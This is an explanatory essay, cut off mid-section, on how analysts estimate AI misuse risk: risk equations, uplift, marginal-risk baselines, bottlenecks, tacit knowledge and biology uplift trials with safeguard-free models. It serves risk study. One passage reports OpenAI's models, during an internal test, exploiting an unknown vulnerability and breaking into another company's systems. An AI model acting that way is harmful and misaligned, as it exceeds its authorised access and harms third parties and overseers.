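# Model-dependent and model-independent factors in AI misuse risk

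## Misuse pathways and the terms of risk analysis

AI misuse risk is the risk that a person will deliberately use an AI model to cause serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or making a weapon. Companies that build advanced models test them for abilities that could help such a person. If a test shows that a model helps more novices complete a hard task, how much more likely is the harm? Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, asks nearly the same question about an imaginary trial in which a model enables a further 10% of science graduates to carry out a difficult laboratory procedure.

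A trial of this kind cannot answer the question alone, because the harm also depends on how many people want to cause it, whether they can get what they need, whether anyone stops them in time, and how much damage follows if nobody does. Some of these factors are model-dependent, meaning that they change as the model becomes more capable. A factor is model-independent if a given analysis holds it fixed whatever the model can do. Telling the two apart requires some vocabulary and a little arithmetic, most of which engineers developed for machines long before language models.

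### From hazard to harm

A hazard is a source of possible harm, and harm is the damage itself, such as deaths, injuries or lost money. A capability is a task that a model can perform, together with how well it performs the task under given conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines "capability" in roughly this way. In misuse analysis, the hazard is usually a capability, which causes no harm until somebody acts on it.

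A misuse pathway is the chain of events from a person's intent to the harm, and an AI model may help with some steps but not others. There are too many pathways to study one by one, so analysts pick a smaller number of scenarios, each of which specifies an actor, a target and a means of attack. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, count 560 possible combinations for cyberattacks alone. They shorten the list by looking at past attacks and dropping implausible pairings, such as amateur hackers against well-guarded military systems. They concede that this favors familiar kinds of attack over new ones that AI might make possible, and they consider the bias tolerable in a twelve-month forecast, though it is harder to defend in longer ones.

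Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which estimated the danger from nuclear power plants, explains the idea with car accidents. An American at the time had about a 1 in 130 chance of being injured on the road in a given year, and about a 1 in 4,000 chance of being killed. Those figures are useful to somebody deciding how to drive, but somebody deciding how to build highways would rather know the national totals, which were 1.5 million injuries and 55,000 deaths a year.

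### The risk equation

Murray and colleagues calculate risk as a product of three terms:

annual risk = frequency of attempts × probability that the whole sequence succeeds × harm per success

For example, if thieves at a railway station make 200 attempts a year to steal a bicycle, one attempt in ten succeeds, and a bicycle costs $500, the expected loss is 200 × 0.1 × $500, or $10,000 a year.

For misuse, Murray and colleagues split the first term into the number of people who try and the number of attempts each of them makes in a year. This separates two possible effects of AI, drawing in new attackers and letting existing ones work faster. They also break the middle term into steps. An expert estimates the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones have succeeded, and multiplying these probabilities gives the middle term. Our bicycle thief has to find an unattended bicycle (say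 0.5), cut the lock (0.4) and ride away unchallenged (0.5), which gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1.

If a better bolt cutter doubles the thief's chance of cutting the lock to 0.8, the expected loss also doubles, to $20,000. Even a bolt cutter that never fails would raise it only to $25,000, because the thief still has to find the bicycle and escape with it. This ceiling assumes that the other terms stay the same. If word of the bolt cutter spreads and more people start stealing bicycles, the first term rises too.

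Because the terms multiply, a zero in any of them makes the total zero. If nobody tries, it does not matter how easy the theft would be. If one necessary step is impossible, it does not matter how many people try. The zero has to be a real one, though, and "very unlikely" is not zero when the number of attempts or the harm is large. It also removes only the pathway to which it belongs. A thief who cannot cut the lock might unbolt the rack. Where a scenario offers several independent routes, Murray and colleagues multiply together the chances that each route fails and subtract the result from one, which gives the chance that at least one succeeds. (Fault trees and Bayesian networks are diagrams for keeping track of such structures.)

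Multiplying the factors of a risk into one number loses information. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of 10,000 deaths and a certainty of ten deaths every year both come out as ten expected deaths a year, but few governments would treat them alike. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) takes an older definition of risk from the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick. It avoids the problem by keeping separate what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be.

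### Why a high score is not a risk estimate

The trial with the science graduates measures only one of the six quantities in Righetti's model of the risk. The other five could be large or tiny, so the same ten-point gain could imply very different levels of risk. This is why Touzet and colleagues insist that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, not its output. A score is not expressed in units of harm over a period of time. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls capabilities sources of risk, not risks in themselves. Yet the leading developers' safety policies mostly set their thresholds by what a model can do.

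A reassuring score on a single test is not an estimate of risk either. Murray and colleagues point out that a capability might look harmless when tested alone and become worrying in combination with another.

To estimate how much risk AI adds, an analyst needs a baseline, which is the estimated risk in a comparison case, usually a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. Uplift is the change in an attacker's performance, or in a factor of the equation, that is due to AI assistance. Marginal risk uses a different comparison, with the tools and models already available. Murray and colleagues first estimate the baseline from case studies, incident reports and base rates (how often an event has happened in a defined population and period). They then ask outside specialists to check the figures. To test this process, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent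 to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one expert in a field with many past attacks to learn from.

Uplift can look large as a ratio but small as a difference. A tenfold increase in a one-in-a-million chance raises it to only one in 100,000, and the ratio is undefined if the baseline is zero. The two measures can also rank attackers differently. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), states may gain less from AI than other actors in relative terms because they start with more skill, but a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms once they combine it with specialists and advanced facilities.

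The word "uplift" is also confusing. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting uses. The research organization RAND uses it for any improvement in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Security Institute applies it to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the difference between one version of a model and the next. Two reports of uplift may therefore measure different things.

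### Where the numbers come from

Analysts draw on five main kinds of evidence. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which evaluators can score many models cheaply. In an expert red-team exercise, specialists try to get harmful behavior out of a model. In an uplift trial, the organizers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model and compare the two groups. Incident data are records of real events in which an AI system played a part. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities and ranges from specialists.

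Benchmarks are the easiest of these to use, and Murray and colleagues rely on them mainly for that reason. But a benchmark stops distinguishing between models once the best ones solve nearly all of it, and Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict real-world risk. Red-teaming is closer to actual misuse, but *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that most exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and few check what a motivated person could have done with an ordinary web search.

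An uplift trial includes that comparison. The control group works without the model, typically with internet access only, and its performance is the baseline. If the random assignment holds up, the organizers can attribute the difference between the groups to the model. It does not always hold up, because members of the control group may use AI without permission or the developer may update the model halfway through. Even a sound result describes only one model, one task and one set of participants, and the *Principles and Guidelines* recommend reading it that way. A study of volunteers also cannot show how many people outside it would want to carry out an attack. For similar reasons, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests with those from laboratory work, and recommends reporting results separately for people with different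 levels of expertise.

The main advantage of incident data is that they come from the real world, but they are sparse. Jackson and colleagues add that it is hard to tell how much of an attack to attribute to the AI and how much to the human. They also expect that as attackers come to use AI routinely, there will be fewer attacks without AI to use as a baseline.

Many of the remaining factors have not been measured directly, so analysts turn to expert elicitation. Murray and colleagues show experts a benchmark task and ask how likely a criminal group would be to complete a given step if it had access to a model that could solve tasks up to that level of difficulty but no harder. The experts answer individually, discuss their answers as a group, and then each revise their own. The organizers combine the revised answers. A single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people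 who know both AI and the field in question, and few people know both. Because the experts reason from the benchmark, a poor benchmark leads to poor estimates even when the procedure is careful.

### Ranges and Monte Carlo simulation

Experts rarely know a probability exactly, so requiring a single exact figure would be misleading. Murray and colleagues ask each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. An expert who gives 90% ranges expects nine out of ten of them to contain the true value. Combining several such ranges into one total is difficult.

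A commuter can't work out the chance of missing a train by adding up either the average or the worst-case times for each part of the trip. If the walk to the bus stop takes 5 to 15 minutes, the wait for the bus 0 to 10, and the ride 20 to 30, the averages add up to 40 minutes and the worst cases to 55. A commuter who leaves home 45 minutes before the train therefore seems safe by the first sum and likely to miss it by the second.

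To estimate how often a commuter will miss a train, a Monte Carlo simulation picks a walking time, a waiting time and a riding time at random from their ranges, adds them up and records whether the commuter caught the train. It repeats this thousands of times. If every value within a range is equally likely and the three delays are independent, the commuter misses the train in about one run in six. In a risk model, the simulation draws numbers of attempts, probabilities and harms, and multiplies them instead of adding. The results form a distribution of possible totals, from which an analyst can read a middle value and a range.

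The calculation assumes that the three delays have nothing to do with one another, but snow can slow the walk, the wait and the ride on the same day. If the delays always rose and fell together, the commuter would miss the train one time in three, twice as often, even with the same range for each delay. Estimates of attack risk have the same problem, because more people would probably attempt an attack if success became likelier. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their calculations leave this link out. They also warn that their method probably understates the total where a few rare and enormous events cause most of the damage. Running the simulation more times will not fix either problem, and a precise-looking output can hide both. Touzet and colleagues caution against giving numbers extra weight just because they are numbers.

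When work on the *Reactor Safety Study* began in 1972, American power reactors had never had an accident with a significant release of radioactivity, so there was no accident rate to measure. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that Norman Rasmussen, the MIT professor who directed the study, proposed instead to calculate the probabilities of a great many chains of component failures and add them up. Notes under the charts in the 1975 summary gave these probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction, but its table of everyday dangers put a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion, with no range. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the agency's historian Thomas Wellock, recounts that an outside review praised the method but attacked the summary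 for its "soothing tones", and that the commission disowned the summary two months before the accident at Three Mile Island. That accident involved a small loss of coolant and errors by operators, both of which the study had listed among the important contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Regulators gradually took the method up again. Its use for AI is much more recent. Righetti and Murray and colleagues published their risk models only in 2025, and when Jackson and colleagues reviewed the field in September 2026, after a workshop with 22 experts, they found no consensus on the state of the art.

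## What it means for a factor to depend on the model

A factor is model-dependent if it takes different values in two cases that differ only in how capable the attacker's model is. The type of attacker, the period and the terms on which people can use the model stay the same. In the less capable case, the attacker may have no useful model at all. An analyst has to specify who is using the model and what that person would have used instead, because both affect how much the model helps. Similarly, a bolt cutter helps a beginner far more than a locksmith, and it helps nobody much if every thief already owns one nearly as good.

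The type of attacker matters because attackers start with different resources. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares each harmful outcome to a gate at the top of a ladder. The rungs are things like expertise, money, materials and staff, and a state or criminal organization already has many of them. A model that supplies the same few rungs to everyone may bring one attacker to the gate and leave another far below it. The comparison is crude because it treats success as yes or no, while a risk model needs a probability. Still, it explains why a single figure for a model's uplift means little unless the attacker is specified.

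The period matters because some factors respond slowly. A new tool can change thieves' abilities within days, but it may take years to change how many people become thieves. The number of attackers could therefore be model-independent in a one-year forecast and model-dependent in a ten-year one. What counts as "the model" also needs specifying. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that what an advanced system can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it.

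### Direct and indirect effects

A model has a direct effect when it makes a step succeed more often, and it can usually do this for only part of a pathway. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes this point about harms that require a chain of tasks, some of them in the physical world. A model can also directly affect the other terms of the risk equation. Murray and colleagues ask their experts about the pace of attacks and also whether a model would increase the damage from a successful one, for instance by raising the ransom a criminal can demand.

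A model can affect risk indirectly by influencing people's decisions. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, warned that if AI makes laboratory work look more achievable, more people may try it, which makes it more likely that one of them succeeds. If a useless model leads twice as many equally skilled people to try, the risk doubles, and no test of the model's abilities would reveal the increase. Righetti's model of biological attacks allows for such an effect by doubling the number of attempts.

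But newcomers are probably less skilled than the people who were already trying. Suppose bicycle thieves make 200 attempts a year, each with a 10% chance of success, and beginners then add 100 attempts, each with a 2% chance. Expected thefts rise from 20 to 22. An analyst who applied the old success rate to all 300 attempts would predict 30.

Sandbrink also mentions that language models could help extremists recruit, or could spread false information that hampers the response to an attack. Such false information would increase the harm per successful attack without making any step of the attack easier.

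### Access conditions

A developer can change who may use a model, at what price and under which safeguards, without changing what the model can do. These access conditions affect risk separately from capability. Suppose that a better bolt cutter doubles a thief's overall chance of success from 10% to 20%, but that shops manage to keep it from half of the thieves. Of 200 attempts, 100 succeed at the new rate and 100 at the old one, which makes 30 thefts instead of 40. The cutter is as good as ever, but the restriction has halved the number of thefts it adds. (This assumes that the shops turn thieves away at random. In practice the most determined thieves would probably find a way to get one.)

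Much depends on whether an AI developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers a computer needs to run it. According to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), people can run an open model on their own machines, where the developer cannot see what they do, and can modify it, including its safeguards. The developer also cannot take the model back once it is released. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and cut people off. But Kapoor and colleagues caution against assuming that closed models are safe, because their safeguards can fail, and add that running an open model may still take expertise and expensive computers.

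The effect of restricting access also depends on the model's capability. Restricting a model that cannot help an attacker achieves nothing, but the same restriction may matter a great deal once the next version can. With open weights, the risk can also change after release, because later modifications can weaken the safeguards further. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) gives this as a reason why a comparison on release day cannot settle how much harm will follow.

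### Factors held fixed by assumption

Sometimes a factor is model-independent only because an analyst has decided to treat it that way. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, define the uplift from an AI assistant as the risk with the assistant minus the risk without one. They assume that the same number of attempts takes place each year in both cases. In simplified form, their calculation becomes:

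uplift = attempts × harm per success × (chance of success with the assistant − chance without it)

Suppose thieves make 200 attempts a year to steal $500 bicycles, and a tool raises their chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2. If the number of attempts stays fixed, the uplift is 200 × $500 × 0.1, or $10,000 a year. But if the tool also attracts 100 more attempts a year by equally able thieves, the annual loss rises from $10,000 to $30,000. The true uplift is then $20,000, twice the estimate with a fixed number of attempts.

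Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, and suggest choosing cautious ones to compensate. But it is hard to tell which assumptions are cautious. An analyst who enters 300 attempts into the formula to be cautious gets an uplift of only $15,000, because the larger number also raises the baseline.

So the number of attempts is model-independent in this calculation but model-dependent in Murray and colleagues' calculation, although both describe the same world. When an analyst calls a factor model-independent, it is worth asking whether there is evidence that the factor does not change with the model or whether the analyst has left the change out of the calculation.

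### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues introduced their version of marginal risk to settle an argument about open models. They define it as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already make possible. To assess it, an analyst names the threat and the people behind it, then describes the risk and the defenses that would exist without open models. The analyst then presents evidence of what open models add, estimates how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

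Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these six steps and found only one complete analysis. They concluded that the other six studies could not show by themselves that open models had increased the risk, but did not conclude that those studies were wrong.

They also applied the method to two threats. For sexual images of real people made without consent, they found a considerable marginal risk, because open models had made it easy for non-experts to produce images of a particular person. For the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, they found a low marginal risk, because both attackers and defenders already had tools for it.

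The second finding dates from February 2024 and relied on the assumption that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defense. Models have since become much better at this kind of work. CSIS describes an incident disclosed in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models, during an internal test, exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Because of this incident, nobody should reuse the 2024 estimate without rechecking it, although the incident does not measure the marginal risk of open models.

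NIST's draft extends the idea to closed models. It recommends that developers assess a new model's risk relative to the models and other digital tools that attackers already have. It also recommends that they consider how many malicious actors there may be, what motivates them, and what physical barriers they face. The AI Alliance, an industry coalition, had urged NIST to align an earlier draft with the marginal risk standard. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the announcement of the second draft, lists a clearer emphasis on marginal risk among the changes.

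### The choice of comparison

Suppose a novice completes a task 5% of the time without help, 10% with internet search, 18% with the best model already released, and 20% with a new model. The new model's uplift is 15, 10 or 2 percentage points, depending on which of the first three conditions is the baseline.

Comparing people who use a model with people who have no help at all attributes to the model whatever they could have found with a search engine. Sandbrink describes a one-hour exercise in which students without scientific training used language models to gather sensitive biological information. No second group did the same task with only the internet, so the exercise could not show how much the models had added. Kapoor and colleagues similarly criticize evidence that open models can produce accurate information on dangerous pathogens, because much of that information is already online.

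Comparing a new model with those already released is closer to the developer's actual decision, which is whether this release would make things worse. But the comparison works only if attackers can get the earlier models and would use them. It also accepts as given any risk those models have already added. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, call this a "post-AI" baseline. Their "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they meant.

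In principle, the comparisons add up. In the example, search adds 5 points to unaided performance, the earlier model adds 8 more, and the new model adds another 2, for a total of 15. Looking only at the last number can mislead because it leaves out the other 13 points.

### How small increases add up

Suppose a developer will release any model that raises an attacker's chance of success by no more than two percentage points over the previous model. After ten such releases, the chance could have risen from 10% to 30%, tripling the expected loss without the developer ever breaking its rule.

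*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "boiling frog" effect. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the same practice a "slippery slope" and objects to it most strongly for open models, which nobody can withdraw once the total is too high. Competition makes the problem worse. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), if developers count the models they expect from their rivals, each might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

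*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the objection more bluntly and compares AI developers to laboratories that each run a risk of starting a pandemic. In the comments, one reader imagines three developers who are each, independently, 80% likely to cause a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 99.2%, and it falls only to 96% if one developer drops out. Each developer can therefore truthfully say that its marginal contribution is about three percentage points, although together they make a catastrophe nearly certain.

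The developers reply that one company's restraint may achieve very little. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, the safety policies of at least six developers referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic reasoned that if another developer had released a comparably dangerous model without equivalent protections, relaxing its own protections would add little risk. In that case, it would also push for regulation to reduce the total risk. OpenAI made a similar argument, but promised to remain more protective than the other developer and to acknowledge any change publicly.

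Williams and colleagues find this intuitive, and they consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, partly because it is easier to estimate than total risk. But they doubt that total risk would stay level. A second poorly protected model reaches more users, which for some harms means more risk. Two models with different strengths may also be more dangerous together than either is alone. A developer also can't easily tell how capable a rival's model is or how well its protections work, because rivals keep some of that information private.

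The objection shows that a comparison with existing models is incomplete, not that it is wrong. A developer still needs that comparison to know what its next release will change, but anyone who wants to know whether the world has become too dangerous needs the total increase in risk, measured from a fixed baseline. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers say which baseline they use and prepare to bring the total down before it becomes unacceptable.

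### Raising the ceiling and widening access

So far, uplift has meant doing the same harm more often, but a model might also make a worse kind of harm possible. Sandbrink links these two effects to different kinds of AI. He argued that language models would mainly widen access by giving more people abilities that only experts had before. Biological design tools, which are AI systems trained on biological data to design proteins and the like, would mainly increase the worst harm that even a skilled group could cause.

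In the risk equation, wider access increases the number of people with a realistic chance of success, while a higher ceiling increases the harm per success. In bicycle theft, for example, a cheap bolt cutter widens access, and a truck that can carry off the whole rack raises the ceiling, even if few thieves can drive one.

A trial with novices may detect that AI lets more people do a task but miss that it extends what experts can do. CSIS reports that in August 2026 researchers used AI to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, tested nearly 300 of them and obtained 16 that worked. The project extended what a skilled team can do, but it needed expert researchers, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory work, so it is poor evidence about what a beginner could do.

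Sandbrink worried most about both effects happening together, so that many people could reach a higher ceiling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one step in that direction. Developers are adding chat interfaces to chemical and biological design software, which lets people without much expertise operate it, though making anything with it is still much harder. The distinction between language models and design tools may also blur over time, since Sandbrink expected that language models trained on biological data could become the most powerful design tools.

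### Why the fixed factors still matter

When risk is a product of factors, an analyst can ignore the factors that AI doesn't change only if they measure AI's effect as a ratio. For example, the better bolt cutter would have doubled the expected loss regardless of the number of attempts.

The size of the increase, however, depends on the number of attempts. The annual loss rose by $10,000 at the station with 200 attempts a year, but it would rise by only $200 at a station with four. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that a 5% increase in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% increase in deaths from shark attacks, and therefore recommends stating the increase in absolute terms. An error in a model-independent factor carries over into that figure. If the true number of attempts is ten times the estimate, the true uplift is also ten times the estimate.

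Small improvements also compound. If a model makes each of three steps 1.5 times as likely to succeed, the overall chance of success rises by a factor of nearly 3.4, which is easy to miss when testing the steps one at a time.

### Bottlenecks and layered defenses

This compounding is limited because no probability can exceed one. Suppose a thief at a guarded bicycle park has a 0.9 chance of finding a suitable bicycle, a 0.8 chance of cutting the lock and a 0.01 chance of getting past the guard. The overall chance of success is 0.0072. A tool that made the first two steps certain would raise the overall chance only to 0.01, while one that raised the chance of getting past the guard to 0.5 would raise it to 0.36, 50 times the original figure. Similarly, a model can perform very well on every step except the bottleneck and barely change the risk. NIST's draft allows for this possibility, noting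 that existing controls on physical materials may matter substantially more than anything a model can do.

However, bottlenecks can move. Once the thief has an easy way past the guard, the lock becomes the weakest point in the plan. Help with the easy steps may also help indirectly with the hard ones, since a thief who spends less time on locks has more time to study the guard's routine. Multiplying fixed probabilities doesn't account for these effects. One alternative is to measure the resources each step takes. Murray and colleagues describe how Rodriguez and colleagues do this for cyberattacks. They count a step as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the attack's total resources, then measure how much AI reduces the resources needed for that step. Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities, which they think may apply to more kinds of risk.

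Defenders often set up several obstacles so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the others. If three guards each stop nine thieves out of ten, and they make their mistakes independently, only one thief in a thousand gets through. A tool that always gets a thief past one guard raises this to one in a hundred, while a disguise that always fools all three lets every thief through. The added risk therefore depends on whether the same capability defeats every layer. Murray and colleagues ask their experts to consider which defenses would keep working however capable the model became.

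AI can also strengthen the layers of defense. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that estimates of marginal risk account for how defenders will adapt, including by using AI themselves. A factor such as the chance of catching an intruder may therefore depend on the model in a way that favors the defender. After the break-in by OpenAI's models, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events, and according to CSIS the work took hours instead of days.

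## Knowledge, planning and laboratory skill

Biology is a good field for studying how much a language model improves a person's chance of getting a technical step right, because researchers have compared people with and without AI on written plans, computer-based problems and laboratory work. Beginners with a model's help answered biology questions about four times as accurately as beginners without one, but in a laboratory, beginners with a model finished the work no more often than those without.

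A technical step can draw on several different abilities. A baker needs written knowledge (the recipe), planning (what to buy and what to start first), troubleshooting (why the last loaf came out flat) and hands-on skill (when to stop kneading). A chatbot can supply the recipe but cannot do the kneading, and whether it can help a beginner learn to knead is a new version of an old dispute about tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and mentoring and find hard to write down.

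### The tacit-knowledge argument

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), a study of past weapons programs, the security scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made an influential case that tacit knowledge is important. She starts from the premise that written instructions leave out much of what makes biological work succeed. Living material varies, and experienced workers adjust to it in ways they may never have put into words.

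Another premise is that people learn these adjustments mainly by working beside someone who already makes them. Some of the skill also belongs to a team rather than to any one member, so a program can't acquire it just by hiring an expert or stealing notes. Finally, secrecy makes learning harder because it discourages people in a program from talking to one another.

The evidence comes from programs that struggled despite having money and trained staff. Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* covers failures by well-resourced states. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese terrorist sect that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, also had money and scientists, but its biological program failed.

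Applying this argument to AI requires the further premise that a language model supplies mainly written information. If written information was never the bottleneck, even an excellent model will change little. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article in a Georgetown University journal, argues along these lines. It adds that analysts underestimate how hard it is to join the stages of a weapons program and to build an organization that lasts.

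Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, think that discussions of biological weapons often neglect tacit knowledge, but they also call the concept "somewhat slippery" and argue that information technology has already eroded parts of it. An online video, for example, can show a hand movement that a written method can only describe. If they are right, the baseline has been shifting for reasons unrelated to AI, and an old weapons program is an imperfect guide to what a beginner could do today with only the internet.

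### The case against a tacit-knowledge barrier

In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute the premise that written instructions leave out too much. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built an explosive, and they discuss past efforts to document difficult work with viruses. If people can put the necessary steps into words, a model can pass them on, and safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier will understate the risk.

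The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can sometimes do difficult technical work alone. It doesn't show how often such people succeed, since those who fail at home may leave no record. The work was also chemistry, which, unlike much biological work, doesn't require keeping anything alive. The historical evidence that missing skill is a barrier is limited too, because many failed programs also suffered from secrecy and poor management, and it is hard to tell how much missing skill contributed to their failure.

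In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an essay published by the biosecurity organization SecureBio in October 2026, Jia, Bostock and Mak object that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together abilities that differ greatly in difficulty. They distinguish muscle memory, expert judgment that could be written down but usually isn't, and knowledge that a group holds collectively. But they think the time each ability takes to learn matters more for assessing risk, and they estimate it roughly as follows.

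| Ability | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognizing common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the need for expert judgment is a real barrier for beginners, but object that people treat basic laboratory skill as equally rare. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students, including high-schoolers, enter an international competition in biological engineering each year. These numbers show that basic skill is common, but most of those students had teachers and a working laboratory, which a lone attacker might not have.

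The two sides disagree mainly about which abilities an attacker needs. Jia and colleagues believe that the simplest route to harm takes only foundational skills. If they are right, a model that coaches beginners through routine work could make an attack easier, but the same coaching would help much less if the real difficulty is joining the stages together. Historical cases can't show which view is correct, because nobody in them had a language model.

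### Attack plans on paper

The early trials tested planning, which is cheaper and safer to study than laboratory work. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND exercise in which 36 people, in teams of three, planned an imaginary attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. Each participant could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks, and experts then scored how workable the plans were.

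Teams with one of the models scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. With a dozen teams, the exercise could have detected only a large effect. The models also had their ordinary safeguards and sometimes refused to help, so the result reflects those safeguards as well as the models' capability. The models tested are now several generations old.

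OpenAI published a larger trial the same year, with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. The biologists used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse requests, which avoided one of the problems with RAND's exercise. On a ten-point accuracy scale, AI raised the biologists' scores by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the difference suggests that beginners don't always gain the most.

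By July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) had credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with reporting a human uplift trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used basic internet resources and another also used Claude, Anthropic's model, with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the uplift in Anthropic's trials as notable but criticizes earlier studies for using so few people and usually only one model at a time.

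### Beginners on computer-based tasks

Zhang and colleagues, mostly from Scale AI and SecureBio, let participants use several models at once and gave them up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only ordinary internet search. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer coding problems. Each worked either with AI or with only internet search, usually on a single problem.

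Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 2.63 to 6.87, and even the low end is a large effect. On four sets of questions, Zhang and colleagues also compared the beginners with experts who had used the internet but no AI. The beginners with AI did better on three of the four.

The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Everyone knew whether they were using AI, which may have affected how hard they tried, and the results on written questions come from only ten people, however many questions they answered. These limitations seem unlikely to account for a fourfold difference, but they make the comparison with experts less impressive.

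The models often scored higher alone than when beginners used them. So the participants did not make full use of the models, perhaps because they asked poor questions or overruled good answers. A trial with more practiced users might find more uplift, even with the same models.

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models. The questions came from the Virology Capabilities Test. The research group Epoch AI considers this test much more informative about real risk than older biology benchmarks, partly because its designers targeted tacit knowledge.

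According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, the model scored 0.58 on this test, while experts averaged 0.221. Two of the company's other recent models scored 0.55 and 0.59. These scores are so close that they are of little use in judging which model would be more useful to an attacker.

Models are worse at planning what to do next than their written knowledge would suggest. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a benchmark from the company Gamow Labs, gave AI agents the records from 20 real decision points in drug discovery and genomics but hid what the laboratory had decided. The two best agents met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though their responses to a one-sentence hint showed that they had the relevant knowledge.

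OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data, including ambiguous images and conflicting observations. The benchmark is meant to resemble everyday laboratory work more closely than benchmarks built from polished figures in scientific papers. But the model still receives problems that someone else has noticed and recorded in a file.

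### Beginners in a laboratory

Trials in a wet laboratory, where people handle real biological samples, are rare because they are slow and expensive. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) mentions a small one that found no evidence of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including the group with only the internet, so the trial had little room to show a benefit from AI help.

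*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) had the opposite problem. It reports the largest trial of its kind, and Righetti was one of its senior authors. The research organization Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

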